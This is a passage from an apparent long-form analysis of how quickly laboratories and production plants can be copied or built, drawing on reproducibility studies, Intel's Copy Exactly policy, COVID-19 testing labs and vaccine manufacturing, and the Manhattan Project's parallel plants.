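| Disagreement at first | Results did not match | Systematic differences in survival | Up to 200-fold in the effective dose |
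| Main causes | Speed of stirring | Batches of agar, incubators, rules for calling a worm dead | Ways of counting cells, handling drugs and processing images |
| Time to resolve | 1 year | Over 1 year | Up to 2 years |

The breast-cell groups, in Berkeley and Boston, broke tissue down into single cells and sorted them by type with a machine. They spent a year going through every step before finding that they stirred the tissue at different speeds, which nobody had suspected because stirring is such a basic step.

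In the worm project, each laboratory kept 22 strains under standard conditions and recorded when the animals died. The project's leaders, Gordon Lithgow, Monica Driscoll and Patrick Phillips, wrote in a 2017 commentary that removing nearly all the systematic differences between laboratories took more than a year of pilot experiments, according to the University of Oregon's *UO’s Phillips featured in Nature commentary and podcast*. The teams bought agar from the same batch, used the same model of incubator and agreed on when to call a worm dead. They also found that they had been recording the day of death differently. The staff still talk every week to keep their methods aligned.

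By 2025, the choice of laboratory accounted for only about 2% of the variation in lifespan, while differences between repeat trials, experimenters and plates within a laboratory accounted for about 15%. Lucanic and colleagues had found that repeating a test a month later could change the result as much as switching to a different species of worm. By then, a trial in another laboratory was about as informative as another trial in the same one, so the owner could combine their results.

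The drug study measured the dose of each of eight drugs that halves the growth rate of a line of breast cells. Instead of counting cells, one of the five centres used a common kit that measures ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Some drugs change the amount of ATP in each cell, so the kit gave wrong cell counts for those drugs only. Another centre's software had counted dead cells as living. Genetic differences between stocks of the cells, which Niepel and colleagues had expected to matter, had less effect than how staff handled and counted the cells.

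Comparing the centres' results did little to show why they differed because, as Niepel and colleagues put it, "most examples of irreproducibility are themselves irreproducible". One centre had to examine the whole method step by step. Afterwards, a newly hired technician at that centre, using fresh batches of plates and growth medium, matched results from two years earlier. Results from the different centres also agreed much better than at the start, though not as well as those from different scientists within that one centre. Niepel and colleagues estimate that making such a study reproducible adds about 20% to its cost.

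Once the teams had found these causes, they could describe most of them in a sentence each, although the protocol had left them out. An owner who plans ten identical laboratories may therefore have to pay for the long search only once, with the second laboratory, and can give the other eight a corrected protocol.

But some causes are local and can turn up at any new site. The Scholarly Kitchen mentions two laboratories that moved to new universities and could no longer reproduce their own results because the local water contained slightly different ions. In another laboratory, vibration from an incubator's fan affected cells on the top shelves differently from those at the bottom.

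A year is not an average delay, because researchers rarely write about copies that worked at once, and those who give up may never learn what went wrong. Collins heard of one British group that built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and abandoned it. If the search took a year, the hypothetical laboratory would produce its first valid result at month 39 instead of month 30.

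The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which reported in 2025, measured how often laboratories can repeat published experiments without such a search. More than fifty Brazilian laboratories repeated biomedical experiments that used one of three common methods: a cell survival test, a gene activity measurement or a maze test of anxiety in rodents. They completed 97 valid attempts at 47 experiments over about seven years, including the pandemic. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments succeeded, depending on the definition of success. The initiative did not trace each failure to its cause, and some of the original findings were probably false or exaggerated. The success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well an owner could copy an experiment that already works reliably.

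### Intel's Copy Exactly method

In the 1980s, Intel developed each chip process at one site and then moved it to larger factories, where engineers chose newer tools and made their own improvements. Yields in the new factories often lagged for months. Intel responded with a policy called Copy Exactly, which requires engineers to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the length of pipes. They may make an exception only if copying is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming advantage.

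Engineers then check that the two sites match at four levels:

| Level | What engineers compare |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Temperatures, gas pressures, purity of chemicals |
| Each tool | Its effect on a test wafer, such as the thickness of a film |
| The process as a whole | Measurements of unfinished wafers and electrical test circuits |
| The product | Yield, speed and reliability of the finished chips |

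If the films on the test wafers differ, engineers look for the cause in the tool that made them before they run a complete wafer. Without these checks, they might discover the problem three months later in a finished chip and have to search a thousand steps for the cause.

Many small changes add up to a large risk. If a new factory changes 100 of its thousand steps, and each change has an independent 2% chance of causing trouble, the chance that none does is 0.98^100, or about 13%.

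The main drawback of copying a factory exactly is slower improvement. A new factory may have to buy an older model of a tool when a better one is on sale. An engineer with a good idea has to convince a committee from all the sites, and every factory then has to make the change. If a change would raise output by 2% and the review takes six months, the factory loses 1% of a year's output. A new factory that starts with a yield of 60% when the original has 80% loses much more, a quarter of its output, until engineers find the cause.

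Such rules can do more harm in a research laboratory, because its staff are supposed to try new methods. A reasonable compromise is to copy one reference experiment exactly and repeat it regularly at both sites. If the results match, researchers can change other experiments and know that a new result did not come from a faulty instrument or a bad batch of chemicals.

### Moving a drug-manufacturing process

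Drug companies have a formal procedure, called technology transfer, for moving a process to another factory. It typically takes 6 to 12 months for a simple tablet and 12 to 24 months for a biological drug. Engineers at the two sites first compare their equipment and adjust the recipe for any differences. Laboratories at both sites test the same samples to check that their measurements agree. The new site then makes trial batches, often with experts from the old site present, before it starts the validation batches that regulators require.

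This can go much faster, as it did with the COVID-19 vaccines. BioNTech agreed to buy a factory in Marburg, Germany, in September 2020, and European regulators approved vaccine production there in March 2021, about six months later. But the factory already made biological drugs, and its roughly 300 experienced employees came with it.

After a rushed transfer, the contractor Emergent BioSolutions was making vaccines for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca at a factory in Baltimore. In early 2021, ingredients from one vaccine contaminated a batch of the other, ruining up to 15 million doses. American inspectors later found, among other faults, that Emergent had not trained its staff properly.

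### Recruiting and training staff

Laboratories can often find a technician within two or three months, but finding a specialist in a rare technique may take six months or more. Learning to use one instrument is usually quick. Galloway Lab's *Koch Flow Core FACS Training* tells newcomers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to expect a few weeks before they can sort cells without help. The listed sessions total only five hours, so most of that time probably goes on paperwork and waiting for appointments.

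Learning to run a complicated process takes much longer. TSMC sent hundreds of its Arizona factory's engineers to Taiwan, many for a year or more, and brought experienced workers from Taiwan to help install the tools. Sending experts to a new site also takes them away from the old one, so total capacity may fall before it rises.

Suppose a laboratory has 20 trained people, each of whom can teach one newcomer at a time, which takes half of their working time. If training lasts three months, doubling the staff takes 20 × ½ × 3 = 30 person-months of the trainers' time, which the 20 new people make up within six weeks. A tenfold expansion needs four rounds of training, because three only multiply the staff by eight. That takes one year if each round lasts three months, but four years if each lasts a year. Classes and simulators would speed this up for skills that people can learn in a group,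 but would help less with skills that beginners have to practise on a real machine next to an expert.

### What robots can and cannot standardise

A robot does not tire or lose count, and a second robot can run the same program. Niepel and colleagues used robots partly to place drugs in a random pattern on each plate, which would be too laborious by hand. Cells often grow unevenly across a plate, and a random pattern makes this unevenness add ordinary scatter to the results instead of making one dose look stronger than it is.

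The worm project tests automation more directly. In *Automated lifespan determination across Caenorhabditis strains and species*, Banse, Lucanic and colleagues (2019) put the worms on modified document scanners, and software recorded a worm as dead when it stopped moving between images. The table gives each source's share of the total variation in lifespan.

| Source of variation | Scored by hand | Scored by scanner |
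|---|---|---|
| Genetic differences | 19.7% | 21.7% |
| Differences between laboratories | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| Differences between trials in one laboratory | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Differences between plates in one trial | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| Differences between individual worms | 57.4% | 58.3% |

The scanners made repeat trials in one laboratory much more consistent but did not bring different laboratories' results closer together. Part of the improvement may have come from practice, because the teams did the manual tests first. The teams had also removed most of the differences between laboratories before they used the scanners, which left little for the scanners to improve.

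Automation also introduced a new error. One drug that had reliably lengthened the worms' lives had no effect when the worms were on the scanners, because the scanners' light altered the drug. A filter that blocked blue light restored the effect. A second drug also stopped working, and Banse and colleagues could not find out why. All three laboratories used the same scanners, so they could all have got the same wrong result. The project later went back to scoring most worms by hand, partly because people had to check the software's decisions.

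Robots also use the same variable materials as people, and dispensing them precisely does not correct for differences between batches. The Scholarly Kitchen describes several laboratories that spent nearly a year on conflicting results before they found that batches of collagen from one supplier differed. *The GalNAc-T Activation (GALA) Pathway* describes a dispute between two groups about how cells respond to growth factors. One group sent its cells to the other, but this did not seem to help. The sending group's own results turned out to depend on the batch of serum, a blood product that feeds the cells.

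*Applying C. elegans to the Industrial Drug Discovery Process to Slow Aging* adds that worm laboratories differ in how they grow the bacteria that the worms eat and how long they store the growth medium. People often do this preparation even when robots run the experiment. Robots need calibration too, and a technician may solve a recurring fault by cleaning a nozzle every morning without adding the step to the program.

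Chemistry has some of the best evidence that different robots can carry out the same procedure. In 2024, researchers at the University of Glasgow and the University of British Columbia wrote recipes in a common programming language and ran them on four robotic systems in the two laboratories. The products were about as pure as those made by expert chemists, and the yields were similar. However, these were known reactions using well-defined chemicals, which vary less than serum or living cells.

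Autonomous laboratories still rarely repeat each other's biology experiments. In the OpenAI–Ginkgo protein experiment, yields differed tenfold between tubes and plates, which suggests that a laboratory running the same program with different plates or shakers might find that a different candidate performs best.

### Could AI learn the missing details?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how much tacit knowledge would hold AI back. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. They debate when AI systems could maintain and expand their own factories and power plants with no human help. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median forecast is fifty years.

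Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge long before then, because automating the work would be profitable. She also expects AI to learn well enough to work out unfamiliar tasks by reading, experimenting and correcting its mistakes.

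Lee doubts that automation would bring such large gains. He argues that chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already, so the hard part may be the expertise that engineers cannot write down. Both forecasts also depend on how fast robots improve, so the forty-year gap between them reflects more than disagreement about tacit knowledge.

Collins's study supports Lee on the limits of textbooks. It also shows a weakness in Cotra's first reply, since AI trained on what experts do and say could miss a detail that the experts have never noticed. But Lee's scenario is much harder than copying a laboratory, because an owner who builds a second one still has the first, with its staff and working machines. AI could watch both laboratories through cameras and sensors and look for differences.

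Cotra's second reply depends on how long each experiment takes. Suppose two laboratories get conflicting results, and an AI system lists 32 differences between them, one of which is the cause. Staff can remove half of the differences, repeat the experiment, and see whether the results still conflict. Each round halves the number of possible causes, so staff will find the cause in five rounds.

| Experiment | One round | Five rounds |
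|---|---|---|
| Drug test on cells | 4 days | 20 days |
| Worm lifespan | About 1 month | 5 months |
| Battery lifetime | 3 months | 15 months |
| Complete advanced wafer | 3 months | 15 months |

With enough spare capacity, staff could test all 32 differences separately at the same time and finish in one round. This is practical for cells on plates but not for a chip factory with one scanner. Testing takes longer if two differences cause trouble only in combination, or if results vary so much that staff have to repeat every test.

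AI could help most by making the list of differences to test more complete, since the breast-cell groups spent a year on theirs before they considered stirring. A longer list adds little time, because a thousand differences take ten rounds of testing instead of five.

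## How far money can shorten a building schedule

An owner can pay to shorten most steps in the hypothetical thirty-month schedule, but not the three-month battery test at the end. The first months saved are cheap, but each further month costs more, until extra spending saves no more time. The COVID-19 pandemic is a good test of these limits, because governments had plenty of money and an urgent reason to spend it.

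### Ways to buy time

| Method | How it saves time | What the owner risks |
|---|---|---|
| Working day and night | Work continues through nights and weekends | Higher wages, tired workers, more accidents and mistakes |
| Overlapping design and construction | Builders lay foundations while engineers draw the upper floors | Tearing out finished work when the drawings change |
| Ordering equipment before the design is final | Manufacturers start months earlier | Machines that don't fit or that nobody needs |
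| Reserving a supplier's capacity | The order skips the queue | Paying for capacity that stands idle |
| Building before approval | Construction continues during a drug trial or permit review | Losing the whole investment if the answer is no |

In 2016 Tesla doubled the workforce building its battery factory in Nevada to 1,000 people, who worked seven days a week in two shifts. Fernandes and Rigato also mention the Pentagon, whose builders worked around the clock during the Second World War. The Pentagon cost $63 million instead of the budgeted $35 million, although part of the difference paid for a larger building than first designed. Extra workers and night shifts can't speed up every task. Concrete, for example, still takes about four weeks to reach its design strength.

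Paying a supplier for priority helps one customer by making others wait. If every laboratory pays the same microscope maker to go first, they all pay more and the queue stays as long as before.

### The time–cost curve

Suppose the owner of the hypothetical laboratory can pay to shorten design from five months to three, construction from ten to six, instrument deliveries from twelve to eight, and installation and commissioning by a month each. The table uses invented prices to show the cheapest way to get the first result sooner.

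| Month of first result | What the owner pays for | Cost per month saved | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Nothing | – | – |
| 28 | Overtime for the designers | $0.3 million | $0.6 million |
| 26 | A second shift of builders | $0.5 million | $1.6 million |
| 25 | More fitters for the installation | $0.8 million | $2.4 million |
| 23 | More building shifts and faster deliveries | $1.5 million | $5.4 million |
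| 22 | Commissioning around the clock | $2 million | $7.4 million |

The first four months saved cost $1.6 million and the last four $5.8 million, partly because a sensible owner buys the cheapest months first. Also, at month 26 the instruments no longer arrive before the builders finish, so the owner has to speed up both to save more time. In a real project, each step would also become more expensive as it got shorter, because crews get in each other's way and overtime costs more per hour.

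The first result cannot come before month 22 unless the order of the steps changes, because a 22-month schedule already makes every step on the critical path as short as it can be, including four months of permits and the three-month test. If the authorities let builders start while the permit application is pending, and the owner pays for the fastest deliveries, the first result comes at month 20 for a total of $8.4 million.

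Slow projects are expensive too. If each month of waiting costs the owner $0.4 million in rent, interest and idle staff, the designers' overtime more than pays for itself. Such savings may be common. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, in *Time Compression (Dis)Economies*, studied 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010 and estimated that about 88% would have cost less if the companies had built them faster. Finishing one month sooner would have saved $6.3 million on average. These are statistical estimates, and they may partly reflect good managers building both faster and more cheaply. If so, telling a bad manager to hurry would not save the money.

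A banking shock in India provides better evidence that companies can build faster than they usually do. From 2015, the central bank made some banks set aside more money for bad loans, so those banks lent less. Fernandes and Rigato found that companies that depended on these banks started fewer projects but finished existing ones sooner, especially those already close to completion. The effect was modest, as a typical difference in exposure to the shock raised the chance of finishing a project in a given period by 6%.

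New products seem harder to hurry than oil projects. The economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues estimated the time–cost curve for 29 product innovations (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971)). On average, shortening a project by 1% raised its cost by about 1.75%. If that ratio held for larger cuts, cost would be proportional to

(duration)^(−1.75),

so a project 20% shorter would cost 48% more, and one that took half the time would cost 3.4 times as much. Mansfield's 1988 estimate for makers of electrical goods and instruments was much steeper, at 4.3% for each 1% of time, which makes a project 20% shorter cost 2.6 times as much. The ratio probably does not stay constant over such large cuts, so these are rough figures. The difference from the oil projects makes sense, though. Oil companies mostly repeat familiar designs, whereas a team developing a new product often has to wait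 for one result before it knows what to do next.

### Late recruits and slow learning

Hiring more people can even delay a project. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". This became known as Brooks's law, although he called it an oversimplification. New programmers take up the time of the people who train them, and a bigger team has more to coordinate. Doubling a team from ten people to twenty raises the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other from 45 to 190.

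Whether extra people help depends on how much work is left. Suppose a team of ten adds ten newcomers, who spend a month in training and take up half of the original team's time during that month. If the original team had three months of work left, the larger team finishes in two and a quarter. If it had only one month left, the larger team takes about a week longer than the original team would have. Coordinating more people makes both results slightly worse.

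Brooks's law probably applies less to construction than to commissioning. A new pipefitter already knows how to fit pipes, but an engineer looking for a fault in a half-working laboratory has to learn how that laboratory's systems are connected.

In 1989, the management researchers Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool argued more broadly that a company that spends on research at twice the rate for half as long ends up with less know-how than one that spends steadily. They called this effect "time compression diseconomies". To illustrate it, they tell a joke in which a British lord explains that his fine lawn took five centuries of ordinary care of the soil and grass.

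Some knowledge comes only from long use. Metal fatigue in an aeroplane shows up after long service, so an airline can't discover it sooner by buying a second new aeroplane. Similarly, ten new pilot plants produce ten times as much data in a month as one plant, but they can't show what will fail in the second year.

### Testing laboratories in 2020

The pandemic laboratories all used PCR, which copies a virus's genetic material until a machine can detect it. The table shows the time from the decision, or the start of planning, to the first tests.

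| Laboratory | Start | First tests | Days | Tests a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huo-Yan, Wuhan | 29 January 2020 | 5 February 2020 | 7 | Capacity of 10,000, then 20,000 |
| Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, San Francisco | 12 March 2020 | 20 March 2020 | 8 | 1,300 on average, 2,688 at most |
| Broad Institute, Massachusetts | 9 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 16 | 2,000, later over 70,000 |
| Innovative Genomics Institute, Berkeley | 14 March 2020 | Early April 2020 | About 21 | 180, then over 1,000 |
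| Alderley Park, England | March 2020 | April 2020 | Under 21 | Over 30,000 |
| Rosalind Franklin Laboratory, England | September or October 2020 | 25 June 2021 | About 270 | 65,000–75,000 at most |

On 29 January, the Chinese genetics company BGI surveyed the site for a 2,000-square-metre laboratory in Wuhan. It finished the design the next day and had builders at work the day after that. The main construction took 279 workers five days (BGI (2020)). However, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Effect of large-scale testing platform in prevention and control of the COVID-19* that BGI expanded a laboratory that was already testing samples.

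Capacity also grew faster than throughput. Huo-Yan could run at least 10,000 tests a day, but by 6 March it had finished about 163,000, an average of some 5,300 a day since it opened. BGI later reused the design. In January 2021 it had laboratories ready in 20 hours inside a gymnasium in Shijiazhuang, with capacity for up to a million samples a day, according to Li (2021), in *Automated equipment boosts virus testing in Shijiazhuang*. That figure probably assumes that several people's swabs were tested together.

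The Broad Institute, a genomics centre, already had a licensed clinical laboratory with pipetting robots and staff to run them. It had never tested for a virus, but by 13 March, four days after the first phone call, its scientists had adapted the government's manual test to the robots. Crews working double shifts put up walls around the infectious work by 18 March (Harvard Gazette's *Facing a pandemic, Broad does a quick pivot*, 2020). New fume hoods usually take months to arrive, so the institute moved an unused one from another of its buildings. The laboratory later ran more than 70,000 tests a day (Fox Business' *How a pioneering COVID testing lab helped keep Northeast colleges open*). The institute had stopped most of its usual sequencing work to make room for the tests, so some of the new capacity was taken from research.

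The two Californian laboratories relied more on relaxed rules. *Blueprint for a pop-up SARS-CoV-2 testing lab* (2020) names three changes that helped Berkeley. The state let trained volunteers run tests that normally require licensed staff, the FDA simplified its approval of new tests, and regulators licensed laboratories faster. Berkeley extended the campus clinic's licence, borrowed machines and adapted a commercial test. Training and examining each volunteer still took ten working days on average, a large part of the three weeks.

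The Biohub, a non-profit research institute, had a similar arrangement with the clinical laboratory of the University of California, San Francisco. *Rapid deployment of SARS-CoV-2 testing* (Crawford, Acosta and colleagues, 2020) argues that many other university laboratories had the machines and skills to help but lacked the paperwork, quality control and data systems of a clinical laboratory.

Britain opened three large Lighthouse Laboratories, in Milton Keynes, Alderley Park and Glasgow. Each took three weeks, according to Cleaning Matters' *UK's biggest network of diagnostic labs completed in five weeks* (2020). The laboratories' leaders told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that universities lent 400 machines, which the army and navy helped to move, and that 800 people volunteered at the University of Glasgow alone (*Emerging diseases and learnings from covid-19*, 2024).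 The network grew to ten laboratories that could run about 500,000 tests a day. Chris Molloy, its first director, told the committee that available space was probably the most critical thing to keep for the next pandemic. The Alderley Park laboratory went into an empty building and came to run more than 30,000 tests a day (Catapult Network).

### The Rosalind Franklin Laboratory

By autumn 2020 demand had outgrown the network, so the British government decided to build a much larger laboratory in a 225,000-square-foot warehouse in Leamington Spa. It planned for 300,000 tests a day and wanted the first line running in January 2021.

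An engineer at the consultancy WSP claims that the work took nine months, when a project of that size usually takes thirty (Gott, in *Speed of delivery should be front and centre in the UK’s drive*). The designers, contractors and client worked in parallel, and builders assembled the laboratories from prefabricated panels. But the laboratory missed the winter wave it was supposed to help with. When it formally opened in July 2021, only one line was running, though the government had expected nine by June.

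People who had worked on the project told Lovett (*Inside Britain’s £1.1bn Covid lab that no one knows what to do*) that machines broke down repeatedly, trainers were in short supply, and night shifts stopped for two or three hours while staff called support teams in the United States. Officials had also ordered and received equipment for lines they never built. The UK Health Security Agency, which ran the laboratory, disputed several of these claims.

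The agency also disputed the cost. The budget was £588 million, and a Treasury source told Lovett that the estimate had reached £1.1 billion. A parliamentary committee later put the public funding at over £1 billion, The Independent reported. The agency's figures for the laboratory's busiest day are about 70,000 tests (Harries (2024), in *Rosalind Franklin Laboratory*) and 75,000 (UK Health Security Agency). At £1 billion and 70,000 tests a day, the laboratory cost about £14,000 per daily test, compared with £2,000 in the plan. The comparison is harsh, because the totals may include running costs and the laboratory sometimes had too few samples to keep its staff busy. The agency stopped testing there in January 2023 and later gave up the lease.

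The Rosalind Franklin Laboratory took about thirteen times as long to open as Alderley Park and handled only about twice as many tests on its best day, although both ran the same test in converted buildings in the same country. The first laboratories had used machines and scientists that the lockdown had left idle. By the autumn much of that spare capacity was in use, so the government had to buy machines and recruit staff, including school leavers with little relevant experience.

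Even large sums achieve little if nobody makes a decision. Britain has considered replacing its high-containment laboratories at Porton Down since about 2006. The estimated cost of the proposed campus in Harlow rose from £530 million in 2015 to £3.2 billion in 2023, and its best-case completion date slipped by 15 years to 2036. The government had already spent £400 million without making a final choice of site, according to the National Audit Office's *Costs multiply as uncertainty dogs UK health security campus*.

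### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government started Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines. Companies started large-scale manufacturing during the trials, whereas they would normally wait for good results before spending heavily on production. The government carried much of the financial risk. It also backed several vaccine technologies in case some failed (GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021)).

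| Vaccine | First large production award | US authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | $1.95 billion | December 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.5 billion | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1.0 billion | February 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | None |
| Sanofi–GSK | $2.0 billion | None |

About half of the $9.3 billion in the table went to vaccines that reached Americans late or not at all. Pfizer's contract put less public money at risk because the government would pay only for doses the FDA had authorized.

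Suppose a production line costs $100 million, takes eight months to install and has a 50% chance of being useful. Building it before the trial ends wastes $100 million half the time and saves eight months the other half, so each month saved costs $12.5 million on average. That is cheap in a pandemic but might be too much for a research programme with an uncertain payoff.

Most of the production came from existing plants. Moderna hired the Swiss contractor Lonza in May 2020, and Lonza fitted a line into its New Hampshire factory that summer. About eight months after the agreement, it added lines in Visp, Switzerland, at a complex where it already had empty building shells. BioNTech converted the Marburg factory in about six months. By comparison, Britain set up a £200 million vaccine manufacturing centre in 2017 and sold it in 2022, before it was finished.

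Supplies were harder to speed up. The Army Corps of Engineers supervised plant expansions, but one vaccine factory waited four to twelve weeks for chemicals and other materials that used to arrive within a week. By December 2020 the government had given priority to 18 of the vaccine companies' supply contracts (FDAnews' *Vaccine Developers Face Challenges in Scaling Up Manufacturing*).

### Emergent's Baltimore plant

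In June 2020 the government also agreed to pay the contractor Emergent BioSolutions up to $628 million, mostly to reserve space in its Baltimore plant. Emergent had the building and much of the equipment, but also a history of serious quality problems.

The cross-contamination ruined up to 15 million doses, only a small part of the losses. About 240 million doses had to be discarded in late 2020 and early 2021 because of poor quality control. Another 90 million failed later, and about 60 million expired in quarantine, according to The Hill's *Almost 400M COVID vaccine doses destroyed at Emergent BioSolutions facility*. The government stopped production from April to July 2021. After the restart, Emergent had to reject another 135 million doses it made, bringing total losses to over 525 million (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022)). The FDA released more than 180 million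 doses made before the stoppage.

Emergent had received $330 million by the time the government ended the contract (AP's *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker*). The money quickly secured floor space and tanks, but Emergent still didn't have enough trained people or reliable checks. Congressional investigators found that the company had concealed quality problems from inspectors shortly before the contamination became public.

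### What other laboratories could repeat

Using existing rooms, machines and staff saved the most time. In the thirty-month schedule, a finished room with working instruments eliminates all the work between month 3 and month 24. An owner can repeat this for any experiment that runs on common equipment, as long as somebody has spare machines or is willing to stop other work. Reusing equipment is a poor way to expand all research at once, because moving a machine from one laboratory to another doesn't increase the total number of machines.

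Waiving rules mattered less than it might seem. The Broad Institute, which already had a licence, opened within 16 days, compared with eight for the Biohub and 21 for Berkeley. The waivers mainly allowed more laboratories to take part. A government that wanted more materials or chemistry experiments would find few such rules to waive. Medicines are an exception, but Emergent's experience shows the risk of removing the checks as well as the queues.

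Money helped most with production before approval, where it paid for several options at once. It also helped builders finish the Rosalind Franklin Laboratory in less than a third of the usual time, if WSP's comparison is fair. A rich owner could probably get both benefits for a new kind of laboratory, at a high price and with some waste.

Unfamiliar experiments would be much harder to start this quickly. Scientists had used PCR for decades, and they had samples known to contain the virus and samples known not to, so they could tell at once whether a new set-up worked. The Biohub needed less than seven hours to process a batch of 84 samples, so it could correct a mistake and try again the next day. A battery laboratory with a borrowed room, borrowed test channels and experienced staff might also start work within three weeks, but it would wait another three months for its first result on battery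 lifetime, and three more months after every mistake.

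## The Manhattan Project's parallel plants

The pandemic laboratories all ran a test that scientists had used for decades. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, needed factories for processes that nobody had run on a large scale. Its leaders didn't know which would work, so they built plants for several at once.

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, and the project separated it at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, electromagnetically at the Y-12 plant, by gaseous diffusion at K-25 and by thermal diffusion at S-50. Plutonium comes from nuclear reactors. The chemical company DuPont built a pilot reactor, X-10, at Oak Ridge and three full-size ones at Hanford, in Washington State. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

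### Dates, costs and workers

Most of the dates below come from *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010). The start date of Hanford's B Reactor comes from the National Park Service, and the April dates come from *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011). "Useful output" means the first material that Los Alamos or another plant could use, which was much less than a bomb needed.

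| Plant | Approved | Groundbreaking | First operation | Useful output | Months from approval to useful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-10 | December 1942 | February 1943 | 4 November 1943 | April 1944 | 16 |
| Y-12 | 28 December 1942 | 18 February 1943 | Late 1943 | February 1944 | 14 |
| K-25 | 28 December 1942 | June 1943 | Early 1945 | April 1945 | 27 |
| S-50 | 21 June 1944 | Summer 1944 | Winter 1944–45 | March 1945 | 9 |
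| Hanford (B Reactor) | 28 December 1942 | 27 August 1943 | 26 September 1944 | 2 February 1945 | 25 |

Even K-25, the slowest, took less time than the 38 months that Exyte allows for an American chip factory today.

The next table gives costs up to the end of 1945, from *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). The last column shows how much of each sum was spent on the plant rather than on running it. Wellerstein's source doesn't define the two categories, but he thinks "plant" probably means construction and other one-off costs.

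| | Cost | Share of project | Spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 | $512 million | 27% | 89% |
| Y-12 | $478 million | 25% | 63% |
| Hanford | $390 million | 21% | 87% |
| Clinton Laboratories, including X-10 | $27 million | 1% | 44% |
| S-50 | $16 million | 1% | 68% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% | 50% |
| Whole project | $1,890 million | 100% | 73% |

The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Los Alamos, the best-known part of the project, received only 4% of that. Y-12 was unusually expensive to run, partly because it needed almost 22,000 workers by spring 1945.

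Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, reports that the project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. He estimates that about half a million worked on it before the war ended, roughly four for every job at the peak. On average, 20% of Hanford's construction workers left each month, so a crew of 10,000 needed 2,000 recruits a month to stay the same size. Many left because of illness or poor conditions.

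### The case for several processes

In May 1942 a committee of the project's leading scientists could not choose among four processes, so it recommended developing all of them. On 12 November the project's military committee dropped one, the centrifuge, because vibration kept destroying the test machines. It decided to build full-scale plants for the other three without building pilot plants first, although the plutonium process later got one.

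This was a bold decision given the evidence. The gaseous diffusion team had not yet produced any uranium-235, and nobody had made a reactor work. The physicist Enrico Fermi first did so in Chicago on 2 December, one day after General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the project, told DuPont to start designing and building. Groves also did not know how much material the plants had to make. The Chicago scientists told him their estimate for one bomb was right to within a factor of ten, so the true amount could be anywhere from a tenth of the estimate to ten times it.

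The chance that at least one of several processes works is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

where n is the number of processes and p is the chance that each one works, independently of the others. The table assumes that p is 40%.

The last column covers a different risk, which James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, raised in spring 1942. He warned that equally promising methods might deliver six months or a year apart, so dropping some might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The column assumes that every process works and that the finishing dates fall at random within a year. With n processes, the fastest then finishes, on average, 12 ÷ (n + 1) months after the earliest possible date.

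| Processes | Chance that at least one works | Gain from the last one added, percentage points | Average delay of the fastest, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | – | 6 |
| 2 | 64% | 24 | 4 |
| 3 | 78% | 14 | 3 |
| 4 | 87% | 9 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 92% | 5 | 2 |

K-25, Y-12 and Hanford cost an average of about $460 million each. At that price, a third process adds 14 percentage points to the chance of success and saves a month, while a fifth adds 5 points and saves less than two weeks. Lenfle reports that RAND Corporation economists who studied military research in the 1950s also concluded that the benefit of adding approaches falls quickly beyond three or four.

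These figures are too high if one problem can stop every process. If there was a 20% chance that no bomb design would work, three processes would have given a 63% chance of a bomb, and adding more plants could not have raised it above 80%. Building ten copies of one unproven plant leaves the chance of success at 40%, because all ten share any fault in the design.

Backing several processes also gives managers better information before they choose, as Abernathy and Rosenbloom point out in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*. The economist Richard Nelson, who used the bomb project as an example in 1959, recommended starting several approaches while they are cheap and dropping some as estimates improve. Groves cut only the centrifuge before the expensive stage began. He thought if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than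 money.

### From competition to combination

By the spring of 1944 every process was in trouble. Y-12 kept breaking down, and K-25 still had no working version of its most important part, a metal barrier with millions of microscopic holes. X-10's first plutonium samples, which reached Los Alamos that April, underwent spontaneous fission five times as often as earlier samples. This ruled out using plutonium in the simpler of the two bomb designs, in which a gun fires one piece of material into another. In July Los Alamos gave up on the plutonium gun and turned to implosion, a much harder design that uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides.

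The uranium plants eventually succeeded by working in series. Richer starting material lets the same machines make more product. For example, raising the uranium-235 content of Y-12's feed from 0.7% to 0.9% would increase its output by about a quarter. In early 1945 the managers therefore decided to send uranium through S-50, then K-25, then Y-12. No single plant made enough in time, but together they supplied the uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

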